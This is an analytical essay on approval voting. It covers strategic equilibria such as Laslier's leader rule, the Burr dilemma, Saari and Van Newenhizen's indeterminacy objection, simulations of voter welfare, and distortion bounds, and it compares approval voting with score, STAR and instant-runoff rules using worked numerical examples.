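Voters rarely have exact chances in mind, but many have seen a poll. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, showed that in a large enough electorate, voters need to know only who is likely to come first and second. He assumed that each mark has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, which he says some call the "Florida tremble". As the electorate grows, a tie between any given candidate and the expected winner becomes overwhelmingly more likely than a tie between that candidate and anyone else. So the voter can compare each candidate with the expected winner and ignore every other race. The published version, *The Leader Rule* (2009), gave this behaviour its name. According to the eigenletter, a newsletter, Rob LeGrand had independently found the same strategy in 2002.

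- Mark everyone you like better than the expected winner.
- Mark the expected winner too, if you like that candidate better than the expected runner-up.
- Mark nobody else.

In the electorate where 51 voters rank A, B, C and 49 rank them in reverse, suppose a poll shows everyone marking two names. B leads with 100 marks and A is second with 51. A's supporters prefer A to B, so they mark only A. C's supporters mark both C and B because they prefer B to A.

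| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll in which everyone marks two names | 51 | 100 | 49 |
| Ballots that respond to that poll | 51 | 49 | 49 |
| Ballots that respond to those totals | 51 | 49 | 49 |

Once A leads, no voter has a reason to change her ballot. Myerson and Weber call this a voting equilibrium, in which each voter casts the best ballot given the close races she expects, and the resulting totals justify those expectations. As when C withdrew, B has lost 51 marks although nobody's opinion of B has changed.

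Laslier proved that in any equilibrium without ties, the winner is a Condorcet winner. Every voter marks exactly one of the top two candidates, so more than half of voters mark the leader and fewer than half mark the runner-up. Any other candidate's total is the number of voters who prefer that candidate to the leader. This total is no higher than the runner-up's, so it is also below half, and the leader beats every rival one on one. If there is a Condorcet winner with a single strongest rival, the equilibrium exists and is unique.

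When majority preferences form a cycle, an equilibrium without ties is impossible. Suppose 34 voters rank the candidates X, Y, Z, another 33 rank them Y, Z, X, and another 33 rank them Z, X, Y. If a poll has X first and Y second, the leader rule gives X 67 approvals, Z 66 and Y 33. If voters respond to those totals, Z leads with 66, and if they respond again, Y leads with 67. Laslier concludes that approval voting does not solve Condorcet's paradox, because any announced winner will lose to another candidate whom a majority prefers.

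These results strengthen the case for approval voting as a way to find the candidate whom majorities prefer, but they weaken the case that it measures consent. Voters who follow the leader rule need only their own rankings and a poll, so their ballots lack the information about acceptability that Brams and Sanver valued. Two voters who rank the candidates the same way and see the same poll mark the same names, even if one finds every candidate acceptable and the other finds none acceptable.

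### Coordinating on the wrong candidate

Laslier's result depends on voters treating the expected runner-up as the leader's likeliest rival in a close race. In Myerson's later model, the likeliest rival can be someone else. The size of the electorate in that model follows a Poisson distribution, so the numbers of people casting each kind of ballot vary independently. Núñez (2010), in *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting*, found an equilibrium of this model in which a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first does not win.

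An electorate of about 1,000 shows how this can happen. M is the majority favourite, W wins and T trails.

| Voters | Ranking | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | M, W, T | M and W |
| 10 | M, T, W | M and T |
| 250 | W, T, M | W |
| 240 | T, W, M | T |

W has 750 marks, M has 510 and T has 250. These are best ballots if voters expect that any close race will be between W and T, because M's 500 supporters will then mark W to keep T out. With independent random turnout, a tie between W and T is in fact billions of times likelier than a tie between W and M, even though T is 500 marks behind W and M is only 240 behind. The 500 ballots that mark both M and W cannot close the gap between them. For M to catch W, the expected 10 people who mark M without W would have to match the expected 250 who mark W without M. For T to catch W, an expected 250 people would have to match an expected 750.

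But both ties are so unlikely that it is hard to imagine real voters comparing them. Voters who only read the totals would see M in second place. M's 510 supporters would leave W blank, T's supporters would mark W to stop M, and M would win by 510 to 490.

In *Approval voting: three examples*, De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier (2006) constructed two other bad cases in theory. In one election, sophisticated voters give the Condorcet winner no marks. In the other, a ballot with a gap is part of a stable equilibrium.

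Núñez and his colleagues later asked how often such failures occur with three candidates. Durand and colleagues proved that if there is a Condorcet winner, at least one equilibrium under approval voting elects that candidate. They then drew 10,000 electorates at random and looked for equilibria of the kind in the table, in which voters' choices depend only on their rankings. Among the electorates with a Condorcet winner, only 0.1 per cent had an equilibrium of this kind in which that candidate lost.

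They also simulated election campaigns. Each campaign began with a random poll, and after every new poll some voters switched to their best ballot.

| Rule | How often the Condorcet winner won |
|---|---|
| Approval voting | 99.96% |
| Choose-one voting | 66.1% |
| Everyone must mark exactly two of the three | 49.5% |

The comparison is probably too harsh on choose-one voting. Simulated voters settle on the two front-runners in the first poll, which is random and leaves out the Condorcet winner a third of the time, whereas early polls in real campaigns are related to what voters want. The result for approval voting is more robust. It hardly depends on the starting poll, and approval voting still did clearly better than the other two rules when half the voters ignored the polls and marked only their favourite. The simulations did not include instant-runoff voting.

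In the approval simulations, 68.1 per cent of voters marked one name and 31.9 per cent marked two. The winner always had marks from more than half the voters, and almost always no other candidate did. Durand and colleagues think that this gives the winner a kind of majority legitimacy. But such a majority can arise simply because voters mark one of two front-runners, as in Kiewiet's second estimate for 1968.

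### The Burr dilemma

Polls can help allied voters coordinate, but allied candidates may also have a reason to compete. Jack Nagel, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, named this problem after Aaron Burr. If candidates A and B appeal to the same voters, both do best when all those voters mark both of them, but then neither is sure of beating the other. Each therefore has a reason to ask some supporters to mark only one name.

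Weber's example of a divided majority makes the risk easy to measure. Of 100 voters, 30 value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0. Another 30 value B at 10, A at 9 and C at 0. The other 40 want only C and mark only C.

| | B's supporters mark both | B's supporters mark only B |
|---|---|---|
| A's supporters mark both | A 60, B 60, C 40: A and B tie | A 30, B 60, C 40: B wins |
| A's supporters mark only A | A 60, B 30, C 40: A wins | A 30, B 30, C 40: C wins |

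If B's supporters also approve A, A's supporters do best to approve only A, because a certain win for A is worth 10 to them and a coin toss between A and B is worth 9.5. If B's supporters approve only B, A's supporters do best to approve B as well, because a win for B is worth 9 to them and a win for C is worth 0. Game theorists call this Chicken, after two drivers who head straight for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Nagel (2006) points out in *A Strategic Problem in Approval Voting* that all-out competition between the allies turns approval voting back into choose-one voting.

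C wins only if many voters withhold their second mark. If 20 people in each camp mark only their favourite, all three candidates have 40 marks. C wins outright only if at least 21 of the 30 voters in each camp withhold. The risk also depends on how different the allies seem to their voters. Suppose each camp acts as a bloc and chooses without knowing what the other will do. In the equilibrium where both blocs randomise, each withholds one time in 19, and C wins about one election in 361. If each camp valued the other's candidate at 5 instead of 9, each would withhold one time in three, and C would win one election in nine.

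Myerson and Weber found three equilibria for this electorate under approval voting. In two, A or B wins with 60 marks. In the third, all three candidates tie at 40, so C could win. Choose-one voting also has equilibria in which the majority unites behind A or B, but in another the majority splits and C wins outright. The Burr dilemma is therefore a weaker version of the vote splitting that approval voting was supposed to solve.

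Nagel's historical evidence comes from the first American presidential elections, in which each elector cast two equal votes. In 1796 many Federalist electors in New England withheld a vote from Thomas Pinckney, partly to keep him from finishing ahead of John Adams. Adams won with 71 votes, but Pinckney got 59, and Thomas Jefferson of the opposing party became vice-president with 68. In 1800 Jefferson's party withheld no votes, so Jefferson and Burr tied at 73, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose between them.

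Unlike approval voting, these elections limited each elector to two votes. Smith and Smith, who advocate score voting, also point out that in 1800 both allies finished ahead of their opponents. They think Portugal's 1986 presidential election is a likelier example. In the first round, one right-wing candidate won 46 per cent of the vote and three left-wing candidates split the rest. Under approval voting with no second round, the right would have won if left-wing voters had approved only their favourites.

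The dilemma is also less severe when allied voters share aims but disagree about facts. Bouton and Castanheira (2008), in *One Person Many Votes*, study a majority whose members all want the better of two candidates to win but have different information about which one that is. If that shared aim matters enough to them, approval voting has only one equilibrium, in which the minority's candidate loses. A voter who thinks her allies may know something she doesn't has less reason to withhold approval from their candidate.

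### Niemi's objection and Gibbard's theorem

The Burr dilemma concerns organized camps, but Richard Niemi thought that approval voting burdens individual voters too. In 1984 he wrote that having several sincere ballots "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically". A voter who wants to be honest can choose any of these ballots, so she needs another reason to pick one, and the easiest to find is how others are likely to vote.

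Brams and Fishburn replied in the same journal in 1985. They defended approval voting by comparing it with other rules. In 1978 they had proved that it is the most sincere and the most strategy-proof of all the rules that use a single ballot without rankings. The undominated ballots of a voter who ranks A, B, C illustrate this.

| Rule | Undominated ballots | Undominated ballots with a gap |
|---|---|---|
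| Choose-one voting | A; B | B |
| Mark exactly two | A and B; A and C | A and C |
| Approval voting | A; A and B | None |

Each rule gives the voter two ballots to consider, so Niemi is right that the voter may have to think about how others will vote under approval voting. But under the other two rules, thinking about this can lead her to support a candidate ahead of someone she likes better, which cannot happen under approval voting with three candidates.

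This is a good reply to the worry that approval voting makes voters misstate their rankings, but it does not support premise 3. A ballot marking only A and a ballot marking both A and B are both sincere in Brams and Fishburn's sense, but only one can be accurate about whether the voter finds B acceptable. Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, examined approval ballots in multistage procedures and found that most strategic voting consisted of marking fewer candidates than the voter approved of, without misstating the order of preference.

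It would be unfair to hold approval voting to a standard that no other rule can meet. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not immediately apply to approval voting, as Endriss notes, because the usual statement assumes that every ranking has exactly one sincere ballot. But a more general theorem that Gibbard published in 1973 covers any procedure, whatever its form of ballot, that gives each voter a set of possible actions and uses them to pick a winner without chance. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can dictate the result, then at least one voter, with some set of preferences, has no action that is best regardless of what the others do.

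Under approval voting, a voter's best ballot can depend on how others vote. A voter who ranks A first, B second and C third should mark only A if the other voters give A and B 40 marks each and C 30. If they give B and C 40 each and A 30, she should mark both A and B.

Rules that use rankings create temptations of their own. Weber describes a voter under Borda's rule who values three candidates at 10, 5 and 0 and expects a close race between her first two choices. She does best to rank her least-liked candidate second, which gives her real second choice no points. For instant-runoff voting, *Phenomenon like "Burr Dilemma" for IRV (instant runoff voting)* gives an example with 59 voters:

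- 20 rank Hamilton, Jefferson, Burr.
- 10 rank Jefferson, Hamilton, Burr.
- 29 rank Burr, Jefferson, Hamilton.

Officials eliminate Jefferson, his ballots move to Hamilton, and Hamilton beats Burr by 30 to 29. If ten of Burr's supporters put Jefferson first instead of Burr, their favourite, officials eliminate Burr and Jefferson wins. Those voters then get their second choice instead of their last.

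FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked ballots, objects that approving a second candidate can make a voter's favourite lose. The objection is correct, and instant-runoff voting avoids the problem because a lower ranking never hurts a candidate ranked higher. The advantage of approval voting is that voters can always safely approve their favourite.

Only a rule that uses chance can remove every such temptation without making one voter a dictator. Officials could draw one ballot at random and elect that voter's favorite candidate. Everyone would have a reason to vote honestly, but a candidate with one supporter could win.

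### Laboratory experiments

Theorists assume that voters work out which ballot serves them best. Experimenters can test this, usually by paying participants according to which candidate wins, so that the experimenters know everyone's preferences in advance.

Weber, an inventor of approval voting, ran elections of this kind with Forsythe, Rietz and Myerson in 1996, with and without opinion polls. The voters included a divided majority much like Weber's. According to Durand and colleagues, the candidate who would lose to either rival one on one won less often under approval voting than under choose-one voting. But that candidate still won sometimes, and approval voting often produced close three-way races, much like the equilibrium in which A, B and C each have 40 marks.

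Van der Straeten and colleagues (2010) placed candidates and participants on a left-right line and paid participants more the closer the winner was to them. The centrist was the Condorcet winner, and won most often under approval voting. Durand and colleagues mention an experiment by Dellis and colleagues (2011) in which everyone had to mark a fixed number of names, as in the simulations of voters who must mark two. Participants often marked candidates they liked less than someone they left out, and close three-way ties followed. Because participants could not mark just one name, the experiment is a poor guide to how they would use an approval ballot.

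*Evaluating the Properties of a First Choice Weighted Approval Voting System* (Butler and Lin, 2020) reports that Bassi's experiment with students at New York University (2015) found choose-one voting less open to manipulation than approval voting and more socially efficient, meaning roughly that its winners leave people better off overall. This conflicts with the simulations, in which approval voting produced higher total welfare. One possible reason is that simulated voters always find their best ballot, while students have to work it out. That may be easier under choose-one voting, because a voter who knows the two front-runners need only pick one of them.

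In an experiment by Bol and colleagues (2023), participants who had tried both approval voting and choose-one voting had to pick a rule before they knew their own preferences in the election, and they picked approval voting more often. This is some evidence of consent to the voting rule, which is different from consent to whoever wins under it.

### Consent given the alternatives

A defender of premise 3 can accept that marks are strategic and deny that this matters. People always consent within a limited set of options. A patient who signs a consent form would rather not need the operation, but the signature still counts as consent. On this view, a voter who marks Gore only to keep out Bush has consented to Gore, given the realistic alternatives.

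But a surgeon does not operate if the patient refuses to sign, whereas somebody takes office even if a voter leaves every name blank. The voter is therefore closer to Simmons's condemned prisoners, who cannot vote against the execution itself. She has shown that she prefers Gore to the result she fears, which is useful to know, but she has not authorized him as the patient authorizes the surgeon.

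Blank spaces are even harder to explain as withheld consent. In the electorate of 51 and 49, suppose that all 100 voters would willingly live under B. After one poll, the 51 who prefer A stop marking B because they can get A. They are like a buyer who turns down a fair price in the hope of a better one, except that they cannot change their ballots after the count. B finishes with 49 marks, although all 100 voters find B acceptable.

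The marks of C's 49 supporters are just as hard to interpret. They would mark B even if they thought him unfit for office, as long as they preferred him to A. B's total would be 49 whether they admired or despised him.

If the ballot asked voters whom they consent to be governed by, those who answered truthfully would lose some of their influence. For example, if A's 51 supporters honestly marked both A and B, while C's 49 supporters marked only C, A and B would tie at 51. The 51 could have elected A outright by leaving B blank.

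The remaining option is to say that consent only ever meant preferring someone to the realistic alternative. Under the leader rule, the people who approve of the winner are exactly those who prefer the winner to the runner-up, and they would also vote for the winner in a contest between the two. If their approvals are consent, so is every vote in an ordinary runoff, including the French left's votes for Chirac in 2002.

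## What is lost when voters do not rank

A voter who follows the leader rule starts with a complete ranking but submits only part of it. According to premise 4, the rest is not needed. Taken literally, this is too strong even for someone who thinks that consent should decide elections. Suppose that 100 voters all find A and B acceptable and C unfit, and that 99 of them prefer A to B. If they mark everyone they accept, A and B tie at 100 marks and officials have to draw lots. If officials knew the rankings, they could choose A, and every voter would still get an acceptable winner. The premise is more plausible if it means that leaving out the rankings loses so little that the simpler ballot is worth it.

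### How many ballots there are

With *m* candidates, a voter can cast 2^*m* − 1 approval ballots that differ in effect. The voter can rank the candidates without ties in *m*! ways, where *m*! is *m* × (*m* − 1) × … × 1.

| Candidates | Approval ballots that differ in effect | Strict rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 24 |
| 6 | 63 | 720 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 3,628,800 |

With ten candidates, a ranking can hold about twice as much information as an approval ballot. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to identify any approval ballot, and 22 are enough to identify any ranking, even though there are over 3,500 possible rankings for every possible approval ballot.

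A ranking does not show which candidates the voter finds acceptable, a gap that Brams and Sanver wanted to fill. Approval ballots, however, omit the voter's order of preference among the approved candidates. If everyone in the electorate of 51 and 49 marks two names, officials receive 51 ballots marked A and B and 49 marked B and C. Nobody in this electorate ranks B first, but officials could receive the same ballots if all 100 voters did.

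A ballot could ask voters to rank the candidates and draw a line below the last one they find acceptable. With *m* candidates, there are *m*! rankings and *m* + 1 places for the line in each, so there are (*m* + 1)! such ballots, or 39,916,800 with ten candidates.

### Saari and Van Newenhizen's objection

A voter who ranks A, B, C in that order can honestly approve A alone or both A and B, so voters' rankings do not determine the approval totals. Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) illustrated this with a 15-voter example in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, and thought it serious enough to rule out approval voting as a reform.

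- Six rank A, C, B.
- Five rank B, C, A.
- Four rank C, B, A.

A always gets six marks, because everyone else ranks A last. B gets five, plus one for each of C's four supporters who also marks B. C gets four, plus one for each of the other 11 voters who also marks C. If nobody marks a second name, A wins. If two of C's supporters add B and nobody else marks a second name, B wins with seven marks. If three of A's supporters add C and nobody else marks a second name, C wins with seven.

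Any of the three can win here, but they cannot finish in the order A, C, B, although Saari and Van Newenhizen write that any result is attainable. C would need a whole number of marks between B's five and A's six. Doubling each group makes all six orders possible.

| Second marks for B | Second marks for C | A | B | C | Order of finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 8 | A, B, C |
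| 0 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 11 | A, C, B |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 8 | B, A, C |
| 8 | 5 | 12 | 18 | 13 | B, C, A |
| 0 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 13 | C, A, B |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 13 | 14 | C, B, A |

The general proof starts from a balanced electorate, such as six voters, one for each possible ranking of three candidates. If they all mark only their favourite, each candidate gets two marks. Each candidate is also the second choice of two voters, and gains zero, one or two more marks depending on how many of them mark their second choice too. The totals can therefore be 4, 3 and 2 in any order. Saari and Van Newenhizen prove that something similar can happen under every rule that lets voters choose between different ways of turning a ranking into points. These rules include cumulative voting, in which a voter divides a fixed number of votes among the candidates, and Borda's points if voters may leave their rankings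 unfinished.

The problem also persists when the number of voters who hold each ranking changes slightly, so it does not depend on a finely balanced electorate. It can occur when there is a Condorcet winner, and even when choose-one voting would put the candidates in exactly the order that majorities prefer.

Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, replied that indeterminacy is a virtue, because where a voter draws the line between approved and unapproved candidates conveys information. Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *Is approval voting an ‘unmitigated evil’?*, answered that this reply covers only the benefits of indeterminacy. They argued that approval results are indeterminate for most combinations of rankings, and that a small maverick group could therefore decide an election.

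The original example weakens the objection. In it, choose-one voting elects A, instant-runoff voting removes C and elects B by nine votes to six, and the Borda count elects C with 34 points to B's 29 and A's 27. All three rules are determinate, yet each elects a different candidate, so the rankings alone do not determine the winner. Somebody must also choose a rule, and under approval voting the voters make part of that choice themselves when they decide how many names to mark.

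The range of results is also likely to be narrower among voters who read polls than it is in theory. If these 15 voters follow the leader rule, they settle on C, the Condorcet winner, with nine approvals to A's six and B's five. But this is awkward for Brams and his colleagues too, because they defended the flexibility as a way for voters to show how strongly they feel, and voters who follow the leader rule use the polls to decide how many candidates to approve.

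### Finding every candidate who could win

Brams and Sanver found a quick way to test whether a candidate, A, could win with sincere ballots. They check whether A wins when every voter casts the sincere ballot that helps A most.

1. Voters who rank A last mark only their favourite.
2. All other voters mark A and everyone they like better than A.

No other sincere ballots would put A further ahead of any rival. Voters who rank A last have no useful ballot that includes A, so they help A most by marking as few rivals as possible. Other voters can mark A sincerely only if they also mark everyone they like better, and marking anyone they like less would only help a rival. So if A doesn't win with these ballots, A cannot win with any sincere ballots.

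Suppose three of seven voters rank the candidates A > B > C, two rank them B > C > A, and two rank them C > B > A. Head to head, A loses to both B and C by four votes to three, so A is a Condorcet loser. B beats both rivals.

| Candidate tested | Three voters (A, B, C) mark | Two voters (B, C, A) mark | Two voters (C, B, A) mark | Totals for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | C | 3, 2, 2 |
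| B | A and B | B | B and C | 3, 7, 2 |
| C | A | B and C | C | 3, 2, 4 |

All three candidates pass. A wins if everyone casts a single-mark ballot, although four of the seven voters rank A last.

A quicker version of the test compares A with one rival at a time. A rival J rules out A exactly when the voters who rank J first and A last outnumber those who prefer A to J. Anyone else who prefers J to A marks both or neither in the test, so their ballots don't change the gap between the two. In the electorate of 51 and 49, A rules out C because 51 voters rank A first and C last, and only 49 prefer C to A. Both A and B pass. The rankings therefore still limit the result, and the majority in this electorate can be sure of keeping out the candidate it likes least.

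A Condorcet winner always passes this test. More than half the voters prefer the Condorcet winner to any rival J, so fewer than half can rank J first and the Condorcet winner last. Brams and Sanver prove that the winners under choose-one voting, the Borda count and instant-runoff voting also always pass.

Some Condorcet winners can win only if voters are free to mark different numbers of names. Brams and Sanver borrow an example with 17 voters from the economist Hervé Moulin. Six rank A, B, C, four rank B, A, C, four rank B, C, A, and three rank C, A, B. A majority prefers A to each rival, by nine to eight against B and by ten to seven against C. If everyone must mark one name, B beats A by eight marks to six, and if everyone must mark two, B wins by 14 to 13. With approval ballots, A can win by 13 to 8 if the six voters who rank A first and the four who rank A last mark only their favourites,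 while the other seven mark two names.

Brams and Sanver then ask which wins would survive if voters could see everyone's ballots and change their own. They call an outright win strongly stable if no group of voters can switch to other sincere ballots and get a result that all its members prefer. They prove that a candidate can win this way if and only if that candidate is a Condorcet winner. With the ballots from the test, everyone who prefers the Condorcet winner to a rival marks the winner and not the rival. These voters are a majority, so the remaining voters cannot give the rival enough marks to catch up.

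In the seven-voter case, B's win with seven marks is strongly stable. A's win with three marks is not stable even against one bloc, because the two voters who rank B, C, A can add C and elect C by four marks to three. But some bad results can last when voters do not coordinate. In another of Brams and Sanver's examples, three of seven voters put A first, and the other four all rank A last but have four different favourites. If everyone marks only a favourite, A wins with three marks, and none of the four can change this alone. Together they could elect B, who is the Condorcet winner and the second choice of A's supporters.

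Brams and Sanver also prove that rules which elect a Condorcet winner from honest rankings cannot guarantee a stable result. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those rules, because a voter with strict preferences has only one honest ranking but several honest approval ballots, and Brams and Sanver can choose the approval ballots that make the Condorcet winner safest. Their result shows that voters can elect a Condorcet winner in a stable way without ranking anyone, but officials who see only the approval marks cannot tell whether voters have done so.

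### Simulated elections

Researchers who estimate how often approval voting picks a poor winner usually use a utilitarian standard, under which the best candidate is the one who would bring voters the highest total welfare.

Merrill (1991) estimated voters' welfare from American surveys between 1972 and 1984 in which people rated how warmly they felt towards presidential candidates. Under several assumptions about how people would use approval voting, its winners gave voters remarkably similar average welfare to the winners under a rule that looks for a Condorcet winner. Choose-one voting did significantly worse.

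In *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, Shentrup reports the results of millions of simulated elections with five candidates. In range voting, also called score voting, voters give each candidate a number and the candidate with the highest total wins. In one set of elections, 20 voters had random opinions of the candidates, and in the other, 50 voters judged them on two issues. An index of 100 per cent means the best candidate always won.

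| Rule and behaviour | Random opinions | Two issues |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting, honest | 96.7% | 94.7% |
| Borda's points, honest | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| Approval voting, honest | 86.3% | 83.5% |
| A rule that elects Condorcet winners, honest | 85.2% | 85.4% |
| Score or approval voting, strategic | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Instant-runoff voting, honest | 78.5% | 76.3% |
| Choose-one voting, honest | 67.6% | 62.3% |
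| Borda's points, strategic | 53.3% | 51.8% |

The page promotes score voting, and its electorates of 20 and 50 voters are tiny. Still, its figures agree with Merrill's finding that honest approval ballots do about as well as honest rankings counted by pairwise majorities. Counting the same rankings with Borda's points does better by five or six percentage points, but only when voters are honest.

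The figures for Borda's points also help settle a disagreement from 1988. Brams and his colleagues said that Borda's rule, which Saari favours, is highly vulnerable to strategic voters. Saari, in *Susceptibility to manipulation*, found that with three candidates small groups can manipulate Borda's rule less than any other points system, and that approval voting does poorly. Both can be right, because a rule may resist a few strategic voters and still fail badly when everyone votes strategically.

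*The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (Lehtinen, 2008) examines why approval voting does well. In simulated elections with 2,001 voters and three candidates, the candidate with the highest total welfare usually won, whether voters marked every candidate they rated above their own average or calculated their best ballot from noisy polls. In one setting, voters who ranked X second liked X a good deal, while those who ranked Y second barely liked Y, a difference that rankings alone would not show. About 87 per cent of the first group marked X as well as their favourite, while only about 12 per cent of the second group marked Y.

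Lehtinen also found conditions less favourable to approval voting. When voters were unrealistically sure of the polls, many marked only their favourite, and approval voting lost much of its advantage. It also did worse when polls reported expected approval marks instead of first choices, because more people then voted according to who could win and fewer according to how much they liked their second choice. Choose-one voting did nearly as well as approval voting when voters knew how strongly others felt and did not abandon a favourite for somebody they barely liked.

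In *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) tested STAR ("score then automatic runoff") voting in elections with six candidates and 5,001 voters, who cluster into groups with similar views. Under STAR, voters give each candidate from zero to five stars, and the winner is whichever of the two highest scorers more voters prefer. STAR and a rule that elects Condorcet winners performed best. Approval voting also did notably well, but only when voters behaved in the way that suits it.

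Wolk and colleagues also measured what voters gain from strategy. They had voters in a like-minded group switch to a tactic one at a time until the result changed, and recorded how much the last voter to switch gained. A score of 100 per cent would mean that the tactic always replaced an average candidate with the voter's favourite. The best tactic under approval voting, setting the approval cutoff between the two front-runners, scored 10 per cent. Voting for the lesser evil scored 14 per cent under choose-one voting and 3 per cent under instant-runoff voting, and the best tactic under STAR scored 2 per cent. Wolk directs a group that campaigns for STAR, though the model is older than the group's serious campaigning and Quinn had expected it to favour a different rule.

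### The worst case

Averages can hide rare but very bad results, so some theorists study a voting rule's worst case. They measure it by the rule's distortion, which is the largest possible ratio of the total welfare the best candidate would bring to the total welfare the winner brings.

Suppose that each voter has one unit of welfare to divide among ten candidates, and marks everyone worth at least 0.1.

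- 51 voters value W at 0.11 and each of the others at just under 0.1, so they mark only W.
- 50 voters value X at 1 and everyone else at nothing, so they mark only X.

W wins by 51 marks to 50, although total welfare is about 5.6 under W and about 55 under X. The ballots do not record how strongly voters feel, so a voter who barely favours W counts as much as one who cares only about X.

A second shared line at 0.5 would have revealed the difference. If officials counted every candidate above the upper line as 0.5 and those between the lines as 0.1, X would win by 25 to 5.1. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) uses this method, counting each candidate at the bottom of the range in which the voter placed them. It proves how much each further line helps if officials choose the lines well. Its formulas give these limits for one winner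 and ten candidates.

| Shared lines | Greatest possible loss without chance | Greatest possible loss with chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 8.9 times | 4.3 times |
| 3 | 5.4 times | 3.6 times |
| 4 | 4.2 times | 3.2 times |

When voters draw only one line, between the candidates they approve and the rest, the worst loss grows in proportion to the number of candidates, or to the square root of that number if the rule uses chance. Under the rule that uses chance, a coin toss decides whether to use the usual count or pick a candidate at random. This protects voters against the worst mistakes, but it would be hard to persuade them to accept it. On this measure, one more grade may be the most useful addition to an approval ballot.

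Another version of distortion places voters and candidates in a space and judges a winner by the voters' total distance from that candidate. Here rankings can be as uninformative as marks. If A, B and C are at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line, with the 51 voters at A and the 49 at C, the total distance is 49 for A and 50 for B, so A is slightly better. If the 51 are instead just on A's side of 0.25 and the 49 just on C's side of 0.75, the rankings are the same, but the totals are about 50 for A and 25 for B. No rule that uses only rankings and leaves nothing to chance can guarantee a total below three times the lowest possible one.

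Approval voting can do far worse if voters follow a fixed rule, such as always marking two names. Suppose 99 voters stand at candidate X's position, and the next nearest candidate to them, F, is a long way off. One more voter stands at F's position, with candidate G just beyond. If everyone marks their two nearest candidates, F beats X by 100 marks to 99, and the total distance from the voters to the winner is 99 times what it would have been with X. This ratio grows without limit as more voters are added at X.

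*A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls* (Frank and Peters, 2026) gives a method that avoids this. Officials first publish a poll of first choices. Each voter then goes down their ranking, approving candidates until those approved are together the first choices of at least about 38 per cent of voters. If everyone complies, the winner's total distance from the voters is at most about 4.24 times the lowest possible. No other method that combines such a poll with approval ballots and treats all voters alike can guarantee a lower ratio. In the electorate of 51 and 49, everyone would approve only their first choice and A would win.

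Frank and Peters observe that there is no "ground-truth approval ballot" behind a strict ranking. Their recipe produces an approval ballot, but a voter who follows it approves candidates because of other people's first choices, whether or not the voter finds them acceptable.

Pierczyński and Skowron (2019), in *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, studied voters who approve of everyone within a fixed distance. For every electorate, some distance limits the loss to a factor of at most 3.67, though nobody can work out that distance from the rankings. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Metric Distortion via Threshold Approvals*, combined rankings with approvals. If officials know the rankings, the distances between candidates, and which candidates each voter finds nearly as close as his or her favourite, the worst-case limit is about 2.41, compared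 with 3 for rankings alone.

### Ballots that ask for more

Reformers have proposed several ballots that would recover some of the lost information. Suppose again that the 51 voters value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, while the 49 value C at 10, B at 9 and A at 0. Suppose also that everyone votes honestly and finds B acceptable.

| Rule | What voters report | Winner | What it tempts voters to do |
|---|---|---|---|
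| Approval voting | Marks | B | Leave a second choice blank |
| Score voting | A number for each candidate | B | Use only the highest and lowest numbers |
| Preference approval voting | A ranking and a line of acceptability | A | Leave a second choice below the line |
| Majority judgment | A grade for each candidate | A | Grade a rival too low |
| STAR | Zero to five stars | A, if A's supporters give A more stars than B | Exaggerate, but keep the order |
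| Approval voting with a runoff | Marks, then a choice between two | A | Leave a second choice blank, at less risk |

Preference approval voting elects the candidate with the most approvals, unless two or more are approved by over half the voters, in which case it chooses among those by majority preference. This puts approval ahead of ranking, as an advocate of consent might want, but voters can still gain by withholding approval from a candidate they accept. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters approve X, 55 approve Y, and Y beats X by 52 to 48 in the rankings. Y wins. But if six of the voters who accept both and prefer X do not approve Y, Y drops to 49 approvals and X wins.

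Score voting gives voters the most room to express their preferences, and also the most room to exaggerate them. If the 51 give B zero instead of 9, B's total falls from 900 to 441, and A wins with 510. If every voter exaggerates like this, score voting works the same way as approval voting. *Why Range Voting is Better than Approval Voting* reports that only about a quarter of voters exaggerated this way in a 2004 trial held as they left the polls in New York State. But the trial did not fill any office, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

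Brams uses two small examples in lecture slides to criticize both scores and median grades. In each, five voters judge two candidates.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for A | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Total 10, A wins |
| Scores for B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Total 9 |
| Grades for A | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Median 3 |
| Grades for B | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Median 4, B wins |

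In each case, the winner is the first choice of only one voter. With approval ballots, the other candidate would win four to one if voters marked only their preferred candidate. Majority judgment, Balinski and Laraki's rule, also compares median grades, so it could produce the second result. A single voter can overturn that result by misgrading. If voter 1, who prefers A, gives B a 1 instead of a 5, B's median drops from 4 to 1 and A wins.

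Majority judgment elects A in the electorate of 51 and 49. More than half the voters give A the top grade, so A's median is 10 and B's is 9. Unlike adding up scores, taking medians protects a majority favourite whose supporters all give it the highest grade.

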